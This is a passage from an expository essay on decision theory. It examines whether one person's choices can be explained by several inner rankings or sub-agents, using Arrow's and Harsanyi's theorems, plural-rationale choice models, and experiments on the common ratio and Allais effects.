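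A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, since the person might dislike trading or distrust the experimenter. The experimenter would need to find that the person accepts comparable two-step trades when the middle option is one she ranks, and refuses them when it isn't. Even then, to have evidence of sub-agents, the experimenter would need to identify the part that blocks the trade and show that it pursues the same goal in other ways. We can't learn from any of these theorems whether people have parts that can veto one another's choices, or whether those parts can make binding promises, because these are empirical questions.

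## Combining several rankings inside one person

A committee with vetoes is one way to turn several rankings into choices. The members could also vote, or add up how much each option is worth to them. These procedures, called aggregation rules, work the same way whether the rankings belong to separate agents or are one person's criteria. So before looking for sub-agents, we can ask whether an aggregation rule can combine one person's rankings into a single coherent ranking.

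### Three jobs and three criteria

Suppose a woman is choosing between three jobs, X, Y and Z, and cares about pay, interest and location. On pay, her order from best to worst is X, Y, Z. On interest it is Y, Z, X, and on location it is Z, X, Y. She compares the jobs in pairs and prefers whichever is better on more criteria. X beats Y on pay and location, and Y beats Z on pay and interest. But Z beats X on interest and location, so her overall preferences are circular even though each of the three orders is consistent.

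The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, with voters in place of criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that a chooser with such preferences has no best option, and that the order of comparisons can determine the outcome. If the woman compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, she ends up with Z. If she starts with Y and Z, she ends up with X, and if she starts with Z and X, she ends up with Y.

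Counting criteria ignores how much better one job is than another. Suppose she can also score the jobs on each criterion:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Interest | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Location | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |

The totals put Y first, X second and Z third. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a circle, because numbers go in order from highest to lowest. X is still better than Y on two of the three criteria, by 4 points on pay and 5 on location, but Y's 10-point lead on interest outweighs those 9 points.

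Adding the scores only works if a point of pay is worth as much to her as a point of interest. Since utilities have no fixed unit, we could just as well double all the pay scores. But the totals would then be 25 for X, 22 for Y and 14 for Z, and she should take X.

### May's marriage partners

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1954) argued that we should expect people who choose by several criteria to have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners. According to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, x was very intelligent, plain and well off, y was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. As with the three jobs, each partner ranks first on one criterion, second on another and third on the remaining one. Each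 student saw the partners in pairs, on separate occasions, and had to pick one from each pair.

Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May attributed this to their choosing whichever partner in each pair was better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 chose consistently, as people would if they weighed the criteria or cared mainly about one of them.

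Random choice alone doesn't explain the result well. If every student had tossed a coin for each pair, about 15 or 16 would have made circular choices, but only half of those circles would have run in the direction expected from choosing the partner who was better on more criteria. All 17 ran in that direction. Still, students couldn't say they were indifferent between two partners, so some of the circles may come from arbitrary picks.

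Repeating the questions helps to separate the explanations, because someone who counts criteria should produce the same circular pattern each time. In 1957 the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He recorded 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of those from the first test did not recur, and he put these down to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together, and he thought the students were indifferent between them. Rose didn't choose the crimes to set criteria against one another, as May did with potential partners, so his results don't show that May's circular patterns would have disappeared too. In the more recent *Transitive Mate Preferences*, people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners,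 and models without cycles fitted their choices better than models that allow cycles.

May concluded that utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. His evidence, 17 students' choices among three imaginary spouses, is too thin for such a broad conclusion. It supports the narrower claim that conflicting criteria can produce circular choices in a minority of people when someone designs the options to bring them out. Fishburn argues that such preferences are sometimes reasonable, because they can reflect what a person truly feels.

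### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a person could use a better rule than majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem for societies in 1951. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them, rather than examining rules one by one. His conditions are listed below, with criteria in place of voters.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
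- Ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if one option is strictly better than another on every criterion, it is strictly better overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion settles every comparison on which it isn't tied, regardless of the others.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

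Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. The first condition requires the rule to give a consistent answer for every combination of rankings, even when there are many. Three options have 13 possible rankings if we allow ties, so three criteria can rank them in 13³ = 2,197 ways.

Condorcet's pattern is also the core of a standard proof. A group of criteria is decisive if the overall ranking follows it whenever its members agree, even if all the other criteria point the opposite way. By weak Pareto, all the criteria together are decisive. Suppose that pay and interest are decisive as a pair. In the rankings of the three jobs, Y is above Z on both, so Y is above Z overall. If X is also above Z overall, the ranking of X and Z follows pay alone, since Z is better than X on interest and location. If X isn't above Z, then Y must be above X, because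 Y is above Z. The ranking of X and Y then follows interest alone, since X is better than Y on pay and location.

Either way, one criterion determines the overall ranking of two jobs even though all the others disagree with it. By independence, it will do so again however the criteria rank the third job, and a further step extends this result to every pair of options. The same argument shows that any larger decisive group contains a smaller one. Repeating it always leaves a single decisive criterion, which is Arrow's dictator.

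Gregory Kavka argued in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) that a person who has to form one preference out of several values with no common measure has the same problem as a society with several voters. Many philosophers and economists assume that only groups have this kind of problem. Ulrich Krause and Ian Steedman had already applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker in *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker* (1986), whose title refers to Faust's complaint that two souls live in his breast.

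If Kavka is right, we can't assume that a person has one coherent set of preferences for a utility function to describe. This is not yet evidence that the person contains sub-agents. Arrow's theorem applies to a person only if its conditions are reasonable for combining rankings inside one person, and Arrow designed them for voters.

### Can inner rankings vary freely?

Arrow wanted a rule that could handle any rankings because people's tastes differ and change, so whoever designs the rule doesn't know in advance what they will prefer. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Supervenience and the Possibility of Coherence* (1985) that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. Her argument relies on supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. For example, if job X pays more than job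 Y, then X is better than Y on pay, and nobody could reverse that ranking without changing one of the salaries. It would therefore be pointless to require a rule for combining moral criteria to handle rankings that can't arise.

Hurley's argument removes a premise of Arrow's theorem, but a person can still have circular preferences. Counting criteria produces a circle among the three jobs even though their rankings are all fixed. Hurley also objected to versions of the theorem that use only one combination of rankings, arguing that their conditions conflict with supervenience too.

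The rankings may also vary because the options do. A person uses the same way of choosing for many jobs over a lifetime, and those jobs can combine good and bad pay, interest and location in any pattern. If X, Y and Z are labels for whichever three jobs turn up, their rankings will differ from one set of jobs to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this isn't the standard reading of Arrow's framework, in which the options stay the same and only the preferences vary, and that it would make nonsense of some of the theory since built on the framework. Later results may therefore not all carry over, but the person's practical problem remains.

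Constanze Binder, in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2014), defends the unrestricted domain for another reason. She asks when someone who has to combine the outlooks of several identities, such as parent, lawyer and Buddhist, can do so. She wants the answer to apply to anyone, and people have different identities, so she starts by allowing every combination of outlooks and narrows the range only where combining them turns out to be impossible.

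Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule for combining rankings must work for any combination of them. How well this condition fits a person depends on what the parts are. Ranking the same two jobs by pay always gives the same order. Ranking them by interest can give a different order if the person's tastes change, and a sub-agent could change its ranking merely because it learned something. So the theorem is a more direct problem for a person made of sub-agents than for a person who applies fixed criteria.

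Rankings can differ without producing a circle. The economist Amartya Sen showed that majority voting gives no circles if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks best, one that nobody ranks worst, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. The three jobs fail this condition because each comes first once, second once and third once. If her order for location were Z, Y, X instead, Y would never come last, and the majority ranking would be Y, Z, X. Binder adapts Sen's idea to identities with a condition she calls Value Overlap, and shows that it gives the person a transitive overall ranking.

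Gaps in the inner rankings make circles easier to produce. Binder allows an identity to leave options unranked, perhaps because they are irrelevant to it, and one of her impossibility results needs only two identities and more than three options. For example, suppose a woman prefers A to B and C to D as a parent, and B to C and D to A as a lawyer, and has no other preferences. Her two identities never disagree about any pair, but if she follows whichever one has a view, she will go in a circle, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A.

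### Does a person need a full ranking without a dictator?

Arrow first justified the ordering condition by saying that social choices should reflect rational choice-making. James Buchanan objected that Arrow was treating a society as if it were an individual. This objection doesn't apply when the chooser is an individual. Arrow later added that the result of a choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. The woman choosing a job has good reason to agree, because the job she ends up with depends on which two she compares first.

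One could relax the condition by requiring only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. Sen found that some rules then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, but Allan Gibbard proved that each of them gives power to an oligarchy. An option beats another if every oligarch strictly prefers it, but any oligarch can veto this by strictly preferring the other. The pizza committee behaves this way if we record its missing preferences as ties. So anyone who gives up transitive ties but keeps the rest of Arrow's conditions must accept vetoes.

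Non-dictatorship is easier to give up in a person than in a state, because a country that always follows one citizen's wishes wrongs the others, while a mother who always puts her child's safety above her interest in scenery wrongs nobody. Binder describes a lexicographic procedure, which ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. The first criterion is a dictator in Arrow's sense, yet the person can use all her criteria without her preferences forming a cycle, provided that every pair of options can be compared on each criterion. The drawback is that the procedure allows no trade-offs. If pay comes first, an extra pound a year outweighs a commute of any length.

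The word "dictator" is also misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority vote, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member. His preferences therefore always prevail, making him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only follows others. Similarly, if an investigator finds a part of someone whose ranking always matches what the person does, that part may control the choice, or it may reflect a choice made elsewhere.

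### Can a person compare strengths?

Arrow's use of bare rankings and the independence of irrelevant alternatives together exclude information about how strong a preference is. The Borda count brings some of it back by giving points for position. For example, one ranking might be A, B, C, D and two others B, A, C, D. With four points for first place down to one for last, A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 and B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. If B drops to last place in the first ranking, it gets only 9 and A wins. A is still above B in the first ranking and below B in the other two, so the Borda count violates independence.

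The Borda count also rewards lying. A voter who favours A can move B to the bottom of her list and make A win, unless the others notice and do the same to A. Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was intended for honest people. A criterion can't misreport anything, but a sub-agent that wants A has a reason to exaggerate its dislike of B. If some part of a person exaggerated when this could change the outcome and stopped when it couldn't, that would be evidence that the part is an agent.

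Grading avoids Arrow's theorem without violating independence. Suppose the woman grades each job on each criterion and ranks the jobs by their middle grade. If we treat the scores in the table as grades, X has 10, 5 and 0, so its middle grade is 5. Y's is 6 and Z's is 4, which gives the ranking Y, X, Z again. This procedure uses only the order of the grades, and with an odd number of graders it meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But the graders must mean the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "good" is another's "excellent", the impossibility returns in a closely related form. It seems easier for one person to mean the same thing by "good" for both pay and location than for two strangers to agree on its meaning, though nothing guarantees that she will.

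Adding utilities requires more than grading options does, because the utilities must be in comparable units. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one individual's utility to another's. Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare strengths between people. Within one person, the obvious way to compare strengths is to look at what she would trade. If she would give up £3,000 a year for a half-hour shorter commute, we know something about how much she values location in terms of pay. But if she can answer all such questions consistently, she already has a single ranking of jobs and can be described as a single agent. If she can't, like the chooser who had no exact exchange rate between love and money, nothing yet fixes the units. So comparing strengths solves the problem for people who have already decided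 how to make these trade-offs, but Kavka's argument still applies to everyone else.

### Harsanyi's sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what looks like the opposite of Arrow's theorem. Suppose that each part of a person, and the person as a whole, has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is. Then the utility function of the whole must be a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions:

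U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to choice. If the whole also prefers any lottery that is better for one part and no worse for the rest, we can take all the weights to be positive.

This is because expected utilities are averages. By the indifference condition, the whole person's expected utility depends only on the parts' expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each part's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and so is the whole person's. This holds for all mixtures only if the whole person's utility is a sum of the parts' utilities with fixed weights.

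Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's result by using preferences over lotteries, which carry information about the strength of preferences, and by considering one combination of preferences at a time. It shows that a plural description with several utility functions and a unitary one with a single function can predict exactly the same choices. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the jobs example, equal weights give Y, double weight on pay gives X, and both satisfy every assumption. The theorem also assumes that the whole person satisfies the axioms and doesn't prove it.

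Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the whole should satisfy independence (the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, not Arrow's condition). A society that is indifferent between giving a prize to Ann and giving it to Bob may prefer to toss a coin, because the toss is fairer. Under independence, the toss can't be better than giving the prize to either of them outright. The objection makes sense for a person only if the person's parts can be treated fairly or unfairly. If the parts are criteria for choosing a job, such as location, it would be odd to toss a coin between two jobs to be fair to location.

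Harsanyi's result also fails when the parts hold different beliefs. For example, a woman with an ambitious part and a home-loving part is considering a job at a young firm. If the firm grows, it will move her to the capital, which is worth 1 to the ambitious part and −1 to the home-loving part. If it doesn't, she will work from her home town, which is worth −1 to the ambitious part and 1 to the home-loving part. Her present job is worth 0 to both. The ambitious part thinks the firm will grow with probability 0.8, and the home-loving part thinks the probability is 0.2. The expected utility of the new job is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for the ambitious part and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 for the home-loving part, so both want her to take it.

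Harsanyi's theorem still applies to the whole person for lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as rolls of a die, so her utility must be a weighted sum of her parts' utilities. With equal weights, the capital is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her, and the home town is also worth 0. The new job is therefore worth as much to her as her present one, whatever she believes about the firm, even though both of her parts prefer the new job.

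Different weights wouldn't solve the problem. If the ambitious part counts double, we can find another job whose outcomes matter twice as much to the home-loving part, and the gains and losses cancel again. If the outcomes are varied enough, the whole person can respect every unanimous preference and maximise expected utility only by giving one part all the weight and adopting its beliefs. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. The two parts agree about the job only because they disagree about both facts and values, so a sensible person might well ignore their agreement. Criteria such as pay and location have no beliefs, so the problem arises only for a person whose parts are closer to agents.

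### Enough rankings fit any choices

So far we have assumed that we know a person's inner rankings, but an investigator usually has to infer them from the person's choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied models that can use several rankings and apply a different one to each menu (a set of options to choose from). They proved that if a person takes one option from each menu, n − 1 rankings are enough to fit any choices among n options.

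We can explain any set of choices among n options with n rankings. We give each option a ranking that puts it first, and use that ranking for every menu from which the person chose it. In fact, n − 1 rankings are enough. We pick an option L that the person didn't choose from the full menu, discard the ranking that puts L first, and put L second in all the others. Whenever the person chose L, the menu wasn't the full one, so some other option was missing. We use the ranking that puts the missing option first. L is second in that ranking, so it is the best option on the menu.

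Suppose the woman with three jobs chooses X from X and Y, Y from Y and Z, Z from X and Z, and X when she sees all three. Z can serve as L, and the two rankings are X, Z, Y and Y, Z, X. The first ranking accounts for her choosing X from X and Y and from the full menu. The second accounts for her choosing Y from Y and Z, and also Z from X and Z, because Y isn't there. There are 24 ways to choose from the four menus that contain two or more of these jobs. A single ranking fits only six of them, while two rankings fit all 24 if either can apply to any menu.

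A model like this can't be wrong, so we learn as little about a person from it as from a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, call the model "non-testable". Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler were aware of this, and suggested that the explanation is appealing only if the number of rankings is small. Finding two rankings that fit a person's choices among twenty options would be informative, because nineteen rankings can fit any choices among twenty options.

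Even if a small number of rankings describes a person's choices, the person needn't be several agents. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders one dish, then switches to another when he learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, which he never orders. Two rankings describe his choices well, but he may have a single goal and take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen, in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2015), studied models in which all the selves contribute to each choice. Each self has a utility function, and a fixed aggregation rule combines these functions in a way that may depend on the menu. Ambrus and Rozen measured a person's inconsistency by counting violations of contraction consistency, the principle that an option chosen from a large menu should also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. The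 diner violates it once, because he chooses the second dish when frog's legs are on the menu but not when they are removed. Economists often call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same name as Arrow's condition, but it concerns one person's choices from different menus, whereas Arrow's concerns the rankings that go into a rule.

They found that more inconsistent behaviour can require more selves, but not disproportionately many. If the aggregation rule doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, five selves for each violation are generally enough, so someone with three violations would generally need at most fifteen. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model, because a researcher who may add five selves for every anomaly can explain almost any anomaly.

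### Plural models that can fail

Describing a person by several rankings becomes testable when the investigator restricts how the rankings combine. In Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's model, from *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), a person applies two criteria in a fixed order. The person uses the first to eliminate every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu, and the second to choose from those that remain.

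This can produce circular preferences. Suppose our job-seeker first rejects any job whose pay score is at least 7 points below that of another job on offer, then takes the remaining job with the shortest hours. The pay scores are 10 for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z, and the better-paid jobs have longer hours. Between X and Z, she rejects Z and takes X. Between Y and Z, the gap is only 6, so both remain and she takes Z for its shorter hours. Between X and Y, the gap is 4, so she takes Y for the same reason. She prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X, using two fixed criteria and no voting.

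But the model implies that a person who chooses an option from each of two menus also chooses it from the two menus combined. The diner breaks this rule. He takes his first dish when the alternative is the second dish, and would take it if the only alternative were frog's legs, but he orders the second dish when all three are available. Under the model, the first dish must survive the first stage against each rival separately, so it also survives against both together. The second dish could then win only by beating the first at the second stage, but in that case it would also have won when the two were alone. So two criteria applied in a fixed order can't fit the diner's choices, although two freely applied rankings can.

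The reverse also happens. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, study models in which one of two rankings "owns" each menu and determines the choice from it. They describe someone who uses Manzini and Mariotti's procedure and picks x₁ from a menu of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Adding e to the menu eliminates x₁, so she picks x₂. Adding d as well eliminates x₂, so she picks x₃. No single ranking can account for any two of these choices. A ranking that selects x₂ from the second menu would also select it from the first, where x₂ was already available, and the same reasoning applies to the other pairs. Each of the three menus therefore needs a different owner, so a model with only two rankings cannot explain her choices.

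Bhardwaj and LiCalzi also study monotone ownership, in which one ranking controls small menus and the other controls large ones, much as a parent lets a child decide small matters. As a menu grows, control can pass to the other ranking but never returns. A person's choices fit this rule exactly when they violate contraction consistency at most once along any series of growing menus. The diner's choices fit, but those of the person who picks x₁, then x₂, then x₃ don't. In a different model, a quick self makes all choices between two options, and a reflective self may take over for larger menus. Since one ranking governs every pair, the model rules out circular choices between pairs, and May's 17 students would count against it.

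In their most elaborate model, the rankings themselves determine which owner is in control. When the two owners' favourites differ, the one whose favourite is placed higher in the other's ranking makes the choice. If pay and interest were the two owners in the jobs example, X would rank first on pay but last on interest, and Y would rank first on interest and second on pay, so the person would take Y. This looks like a compromise that two people might well reach, but Bhardwaj and LiCalzi leave open whether an owner is an individual, a self or merely a reason for choosing, and their tests don't depend on the answer.

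In the models of Alcantud and colleagues, a person can find several options acceptable, or none. An option is acceptable if more than a certain share of the person's inner voters endorse it, and a voter endorses an option if it ranks nothing on the menu higher. In one example, a single vote is enough. Mrs Watson is renting a film for her children, Alice and Tom. From best to worst, Alice ranks the films y, z, x and Tom ranks them x, y, z. Mrs Watson flips a coin to choose between the children's favourites, so x and y are acceptable when all three films are available, and x and z are acceptable when y is not.

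Some patterns of choice would rule out these models. A voter who finds nothing better than z on a menu will still find nothing better when other options are removed, so z keeps her vote. If a person accepts z from x, y and z but rejects it when only x and z are left, no such set of voters can explain her choices. Alcantud and colleagues prove that any pattern of acceptance that satisfies contraction consistency does fit such a model, whatever share of the votes is required. The same pattern fits a model in which one vote is enough and a model that requires a majority, though usually with a different minimum number of voters. An observer who knew only Mrs Watson's choices could establish that some inner vote would account for them, but not whether it required a single voter or a majority to agree.

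## Experiments with lotteries

Most of the evidence that people violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms comes from experiments with lotteries. An experimenter gives people two choices that an expected utility maximiser must answer the same way, whatever her utility function, and counts the people whose two answers differ. The best-known experiments test independence, the axiom about mixing two lotteries with a third.

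### The common ratio effect

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, offered students in Zurich these two choices, among others:

- 16 francs for sure, or an 80% chance of 21 francs.
- A 25% chance of 16 francs, or a 20% chance of 21 francs.

Someone who doesn't win gets nothing. Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. An expected utility maximiser then prefers the sure 16 francs if u(16) > 0.8u(21). In the second choice, she prefers the 25% chance of 16 francs if 0.25u(16) > 0.2u(21). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives the first inequality again, so she must take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The second choice is the first one with a 75% chance of getting nothing added to both options.

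Many people instead take the sure 16 francs in the first choice and the 20% chance of 21 in the second. In Zurich, where each student faced each choice 11 times, 16% of students usually took the riskier option in the first choice and 62% did in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the experimenter scales down both chances of winning by the same ratio. In a famous example that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

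The French economist Maurice Allais had proposed problems like this in 1953. His most famous one begins with a choice between $1 million for sure and a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million and then the chance of $5 million. With u(0) = 0 again, taking the sure million means that

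u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m).

Subtracting 0.89u(1m) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m), so an expected utility maximiser who takes the sure million must also take the 11% chance of $1 million. Taking the sure million but rejecting the 11% chance is called the Allais paradox, or common consequence effect. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, which the second choice replaces with an 89% chance of nothing.

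The Zurich students faced smaller versions. In one, 35% usually chose a lottery with a 15% chance of 23 francs and an 80% chance of 17 over a sure 17 francs. The share who usually took the riskier option rose to 59% when the choice was between a 15% chance of 23 francs and a 20% chance of 17. But in another version, with different prizes and probabilities, the share barely changed (33% and 34%).

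### How noise can imitate a violation

In 2023 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Valentyn Panchenko and Andreas Ortmann published a meta-analysis of 143 experiments on the common ratio effect, with nearly 15,000 participants. On average, 67% of people took the safer option in the first choice and 48% in the second. Almost four in five of the experiments pointed towards the effect.

These figures don't settle the matter, because people often choose differently when given the same options again. For the lotteries used to test the two effects, the Zurich students picked the same option all 11 times in 42% of cases, and every student switched at least once. Economists represent this noise with random utility models, in which a person compares the options' utilities plus a random error.

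Noise can produce the common ratio effect in someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose a woman has utilities u(16) = 10 and u(21) = 12. In the first choice, the sure 16 francs has an expected utility of 10 and the 80% chance of 21 francs has 9.6, so the safer option leads by 0.4. In the second choice, the expected utilities are 2.5 and 2.4, so it leads by only 0.1. Suppose also that each time she chooses, a random error is added to the safer option's lead, and that the error is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. She then takes the safer option with probability 0.9 in the first choice and 0.6 in the second.

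If 100 people like her make each choice once, with independent errors, we can expect 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36 to choose the safer option first and the riskier one second, and only 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 to do the reverse. An experimenter would see a strong common ratio effect, although everyone prefers the safer option in both choices. Dividing the probabilities by four brought the two options closer in value, which made mistakes more likely.

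Random variation in the woman's tastes does not have this effect. Her utilities for 16 and 21 francs may change between choices, but she can still maximise expected utility at each moment. For any given utilities, the safer option is better in both choices or in neither, so she is equally likely to take it in each, provided her tastes vary in the same way each time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, regard varying tastes as the proper random version of expected utility theory. They object that adding a separate error to each lottery's utility builds in violations of independence. This is a fair point about the theory, but psychologists have long found that people make more mistakes when options are close in value, as the model with errors implies.

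### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people to value lotteries. In our example, a person would first state the sure amount m₁ that she likes as much as an 80% chance of 21 francs, and then the amount m₂ that makes a 25% chance of m₂ as good as a 20% chance of 21. Under expected utility theory, u(m₁) = 0.8u(21) and 0.25u(m₂) = 0.2u(21), so the two amounts should be equal. Someone with a real preference for the common ratio pattern would state an m₁ below 16 and an m₂ above 16.

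Noise affects both answers, but errors that average zero shouldn't make one amount systematically higher than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the valuations showed no systematic preference for the common ratio pattern. The participants also made ordinary choices between lotteries, and McGranaghan and colleagues used these to show how noise could produce the pattern in people without such a preference.

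Valuations can also be biased. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if noise affects utilities rather than the stated amounts, expected utility theory is compatible with almost any pair of average valuations, because errors that average zero in utility may not average zero when converted to money. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, had 252 people value the same lotteries in four ways. Each way gave a different typical ranking, which is further evidence of bias. Still, their model of these errors supports comparing m₁ with m₂, because the two valuations are about equally difficult and their biases should cancel.

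### Using the time people take

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accepted that noise could explain the earlier choice data, and used response times to separate noise from preference. This works because people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Their 115 students each made 198 choices.

A student who picks the safer option in most of the 11 repetitions may still prefer the riskier one. Noise might often push her slightly towards the safer option and occasionally push her strongly towards the riskier one, with the pushes averaging zero. The strong pushes should produce quick choices. The researchers therefore inferred a preference for option x over option y only if

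p(x)F(x, t) ≥ p(y)F(y, t) for every time t,

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Here p(x) is the share of repetitions in which the student chose x, and F(x, t) is the share of those choices that she made within time t. At any cut-off, she must have chosen x at least as often as y. If she has, every model in a broad class that fits her data gives x the higher utility.

One student chose the riskier option in the second choice 6 times out of 11. If we looked only at majorities, this would count as evidence of the effect, but her response times did not meet the condition, so the researchers drew no conclusion about her preference. Another student's response times met the condition in both choices, indicating a preference for the sure 16 francs in the first and for the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second.

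The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. Among the 94 students whose preferences it identified in both of our choices, 9% preferred the riskier option in the first and 61% did in the second. So at least 52% must have preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Two other common ratio tests gave similar results. The Allais pattern also appeared in two of three tests, though the differences were smaller.

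This is the best evidence that noise doesn't explain the whole effect, because each student's preferences are inferred from that student's own repeated choices. The method still assumes that the noise in utility averages zero and that larger differences in utility lead to faster choices. The experiment used probabilities close to Kahneman and Tversky's, so it doesn't show how widely the effect occurs.

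### A stricter test and a wider range

Echenique and Tserenjigmid proposed a test that needs neither response times nor valuations. An experiment passes only if the majority switches from the safer option in the first choice to the riskier option in the second. The woman with random errors would not produce this result, because she still takes the safer option 60% of the time in the second choice. By this standard, 41% of the 143 experiments in the meta-analysis show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data of McGranaghan and colleagues, each occurs in 10% of experiments.

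The majority's choice can change even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose that 60 of 90 people prefer the safer option in both choices and 30 prefer the riskier one. In the first choice, everyone follows their preference. In the second, the options seem so close to the 60 cautious people that half of them choose the riskier one by mistake, while the other 30 people choose it because they prefer it. The safer option gets 60 votes in the first choice and only 30 in the second, although all 90 people are trying to maximise expected utility.

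Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that if we allow for every such possibility, we will almost never detect a violation. They simulated experiments in which the choosers violated independence. A criterion that allowed for this much noise rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, whereas their test rejected it in 9,727. This is a good reason not to treat a failure to reject expected utility as evidence for it. But the result doesn't rule out a mixed population like the 90 people above, and the repeated choices in Zurich are better evidence on that point.

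The two sides have since moved closer to agreement. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) had 2,102 people value lotteries and choose between them across a much wider range of probabilities. This time the valuations did show both effects when the numbers were close to those in the classic experiments. The common ratio effect was stronger the more the experimenters scaled down the probabilities, and it disappeared when they divided them by two or less. The Allais pattern was slight when the larger prize was likely and reversed when that prize was unlikely.

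Earlier experiments mostly used probabilities for which the effects are strong. A third of the 143 common ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's exact probabilities, and 34 of 81 Allais experiments used Allais's. In the Allais experiments that used other probabilities, the average result was slightly in the opposite direction. People therefore violate independence, but not always in the direction that made Allais's problem famous.

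### One chooser with prospect theory preferences

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the classic pattern with two functions. A value function v gives the worth of gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the person's present position. A weighting function w converts each probability into a decision weight. Common forms are

v(x) = x^γ for gains and v(x) = −λ(−x)^γ for losses,

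w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ).

A lottery that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth w(p)v(x). A γ below 1 makes each extra franc worth less than the one before, and a λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. The weight w(p) equals p when σ = 1, but when σ is somewhat below 1, it is greater than p for small probabilities and less than p for large ones.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid used γ = 0.8 and σ = 0.7 in one of their simulations. Here is what these numbers give for our two choices:

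| Option | Decision weight | Value of the prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 francs for sure | 1 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| 80% chance of 21 francs | 0.676 | 11.42 | 7.72 |
| 25% chance of 16 francs | 0.293 | 9.19 | 2.69 |
| 20% chance of 21 francs | 0.256 | 11.42 | 2.92 |

This person takes the sure 16 francs in the first choice and the 20% chance of 21 francs in the second. Moving from certainty to an 80% chance lowers the decision weight by about a third, but moving from 25% to 20% lowers it by only about an eighth, although both changes cut the probability by a fifth. If we set σ = 1 and keep the same value function, she narrowly prefers the safer option both times.

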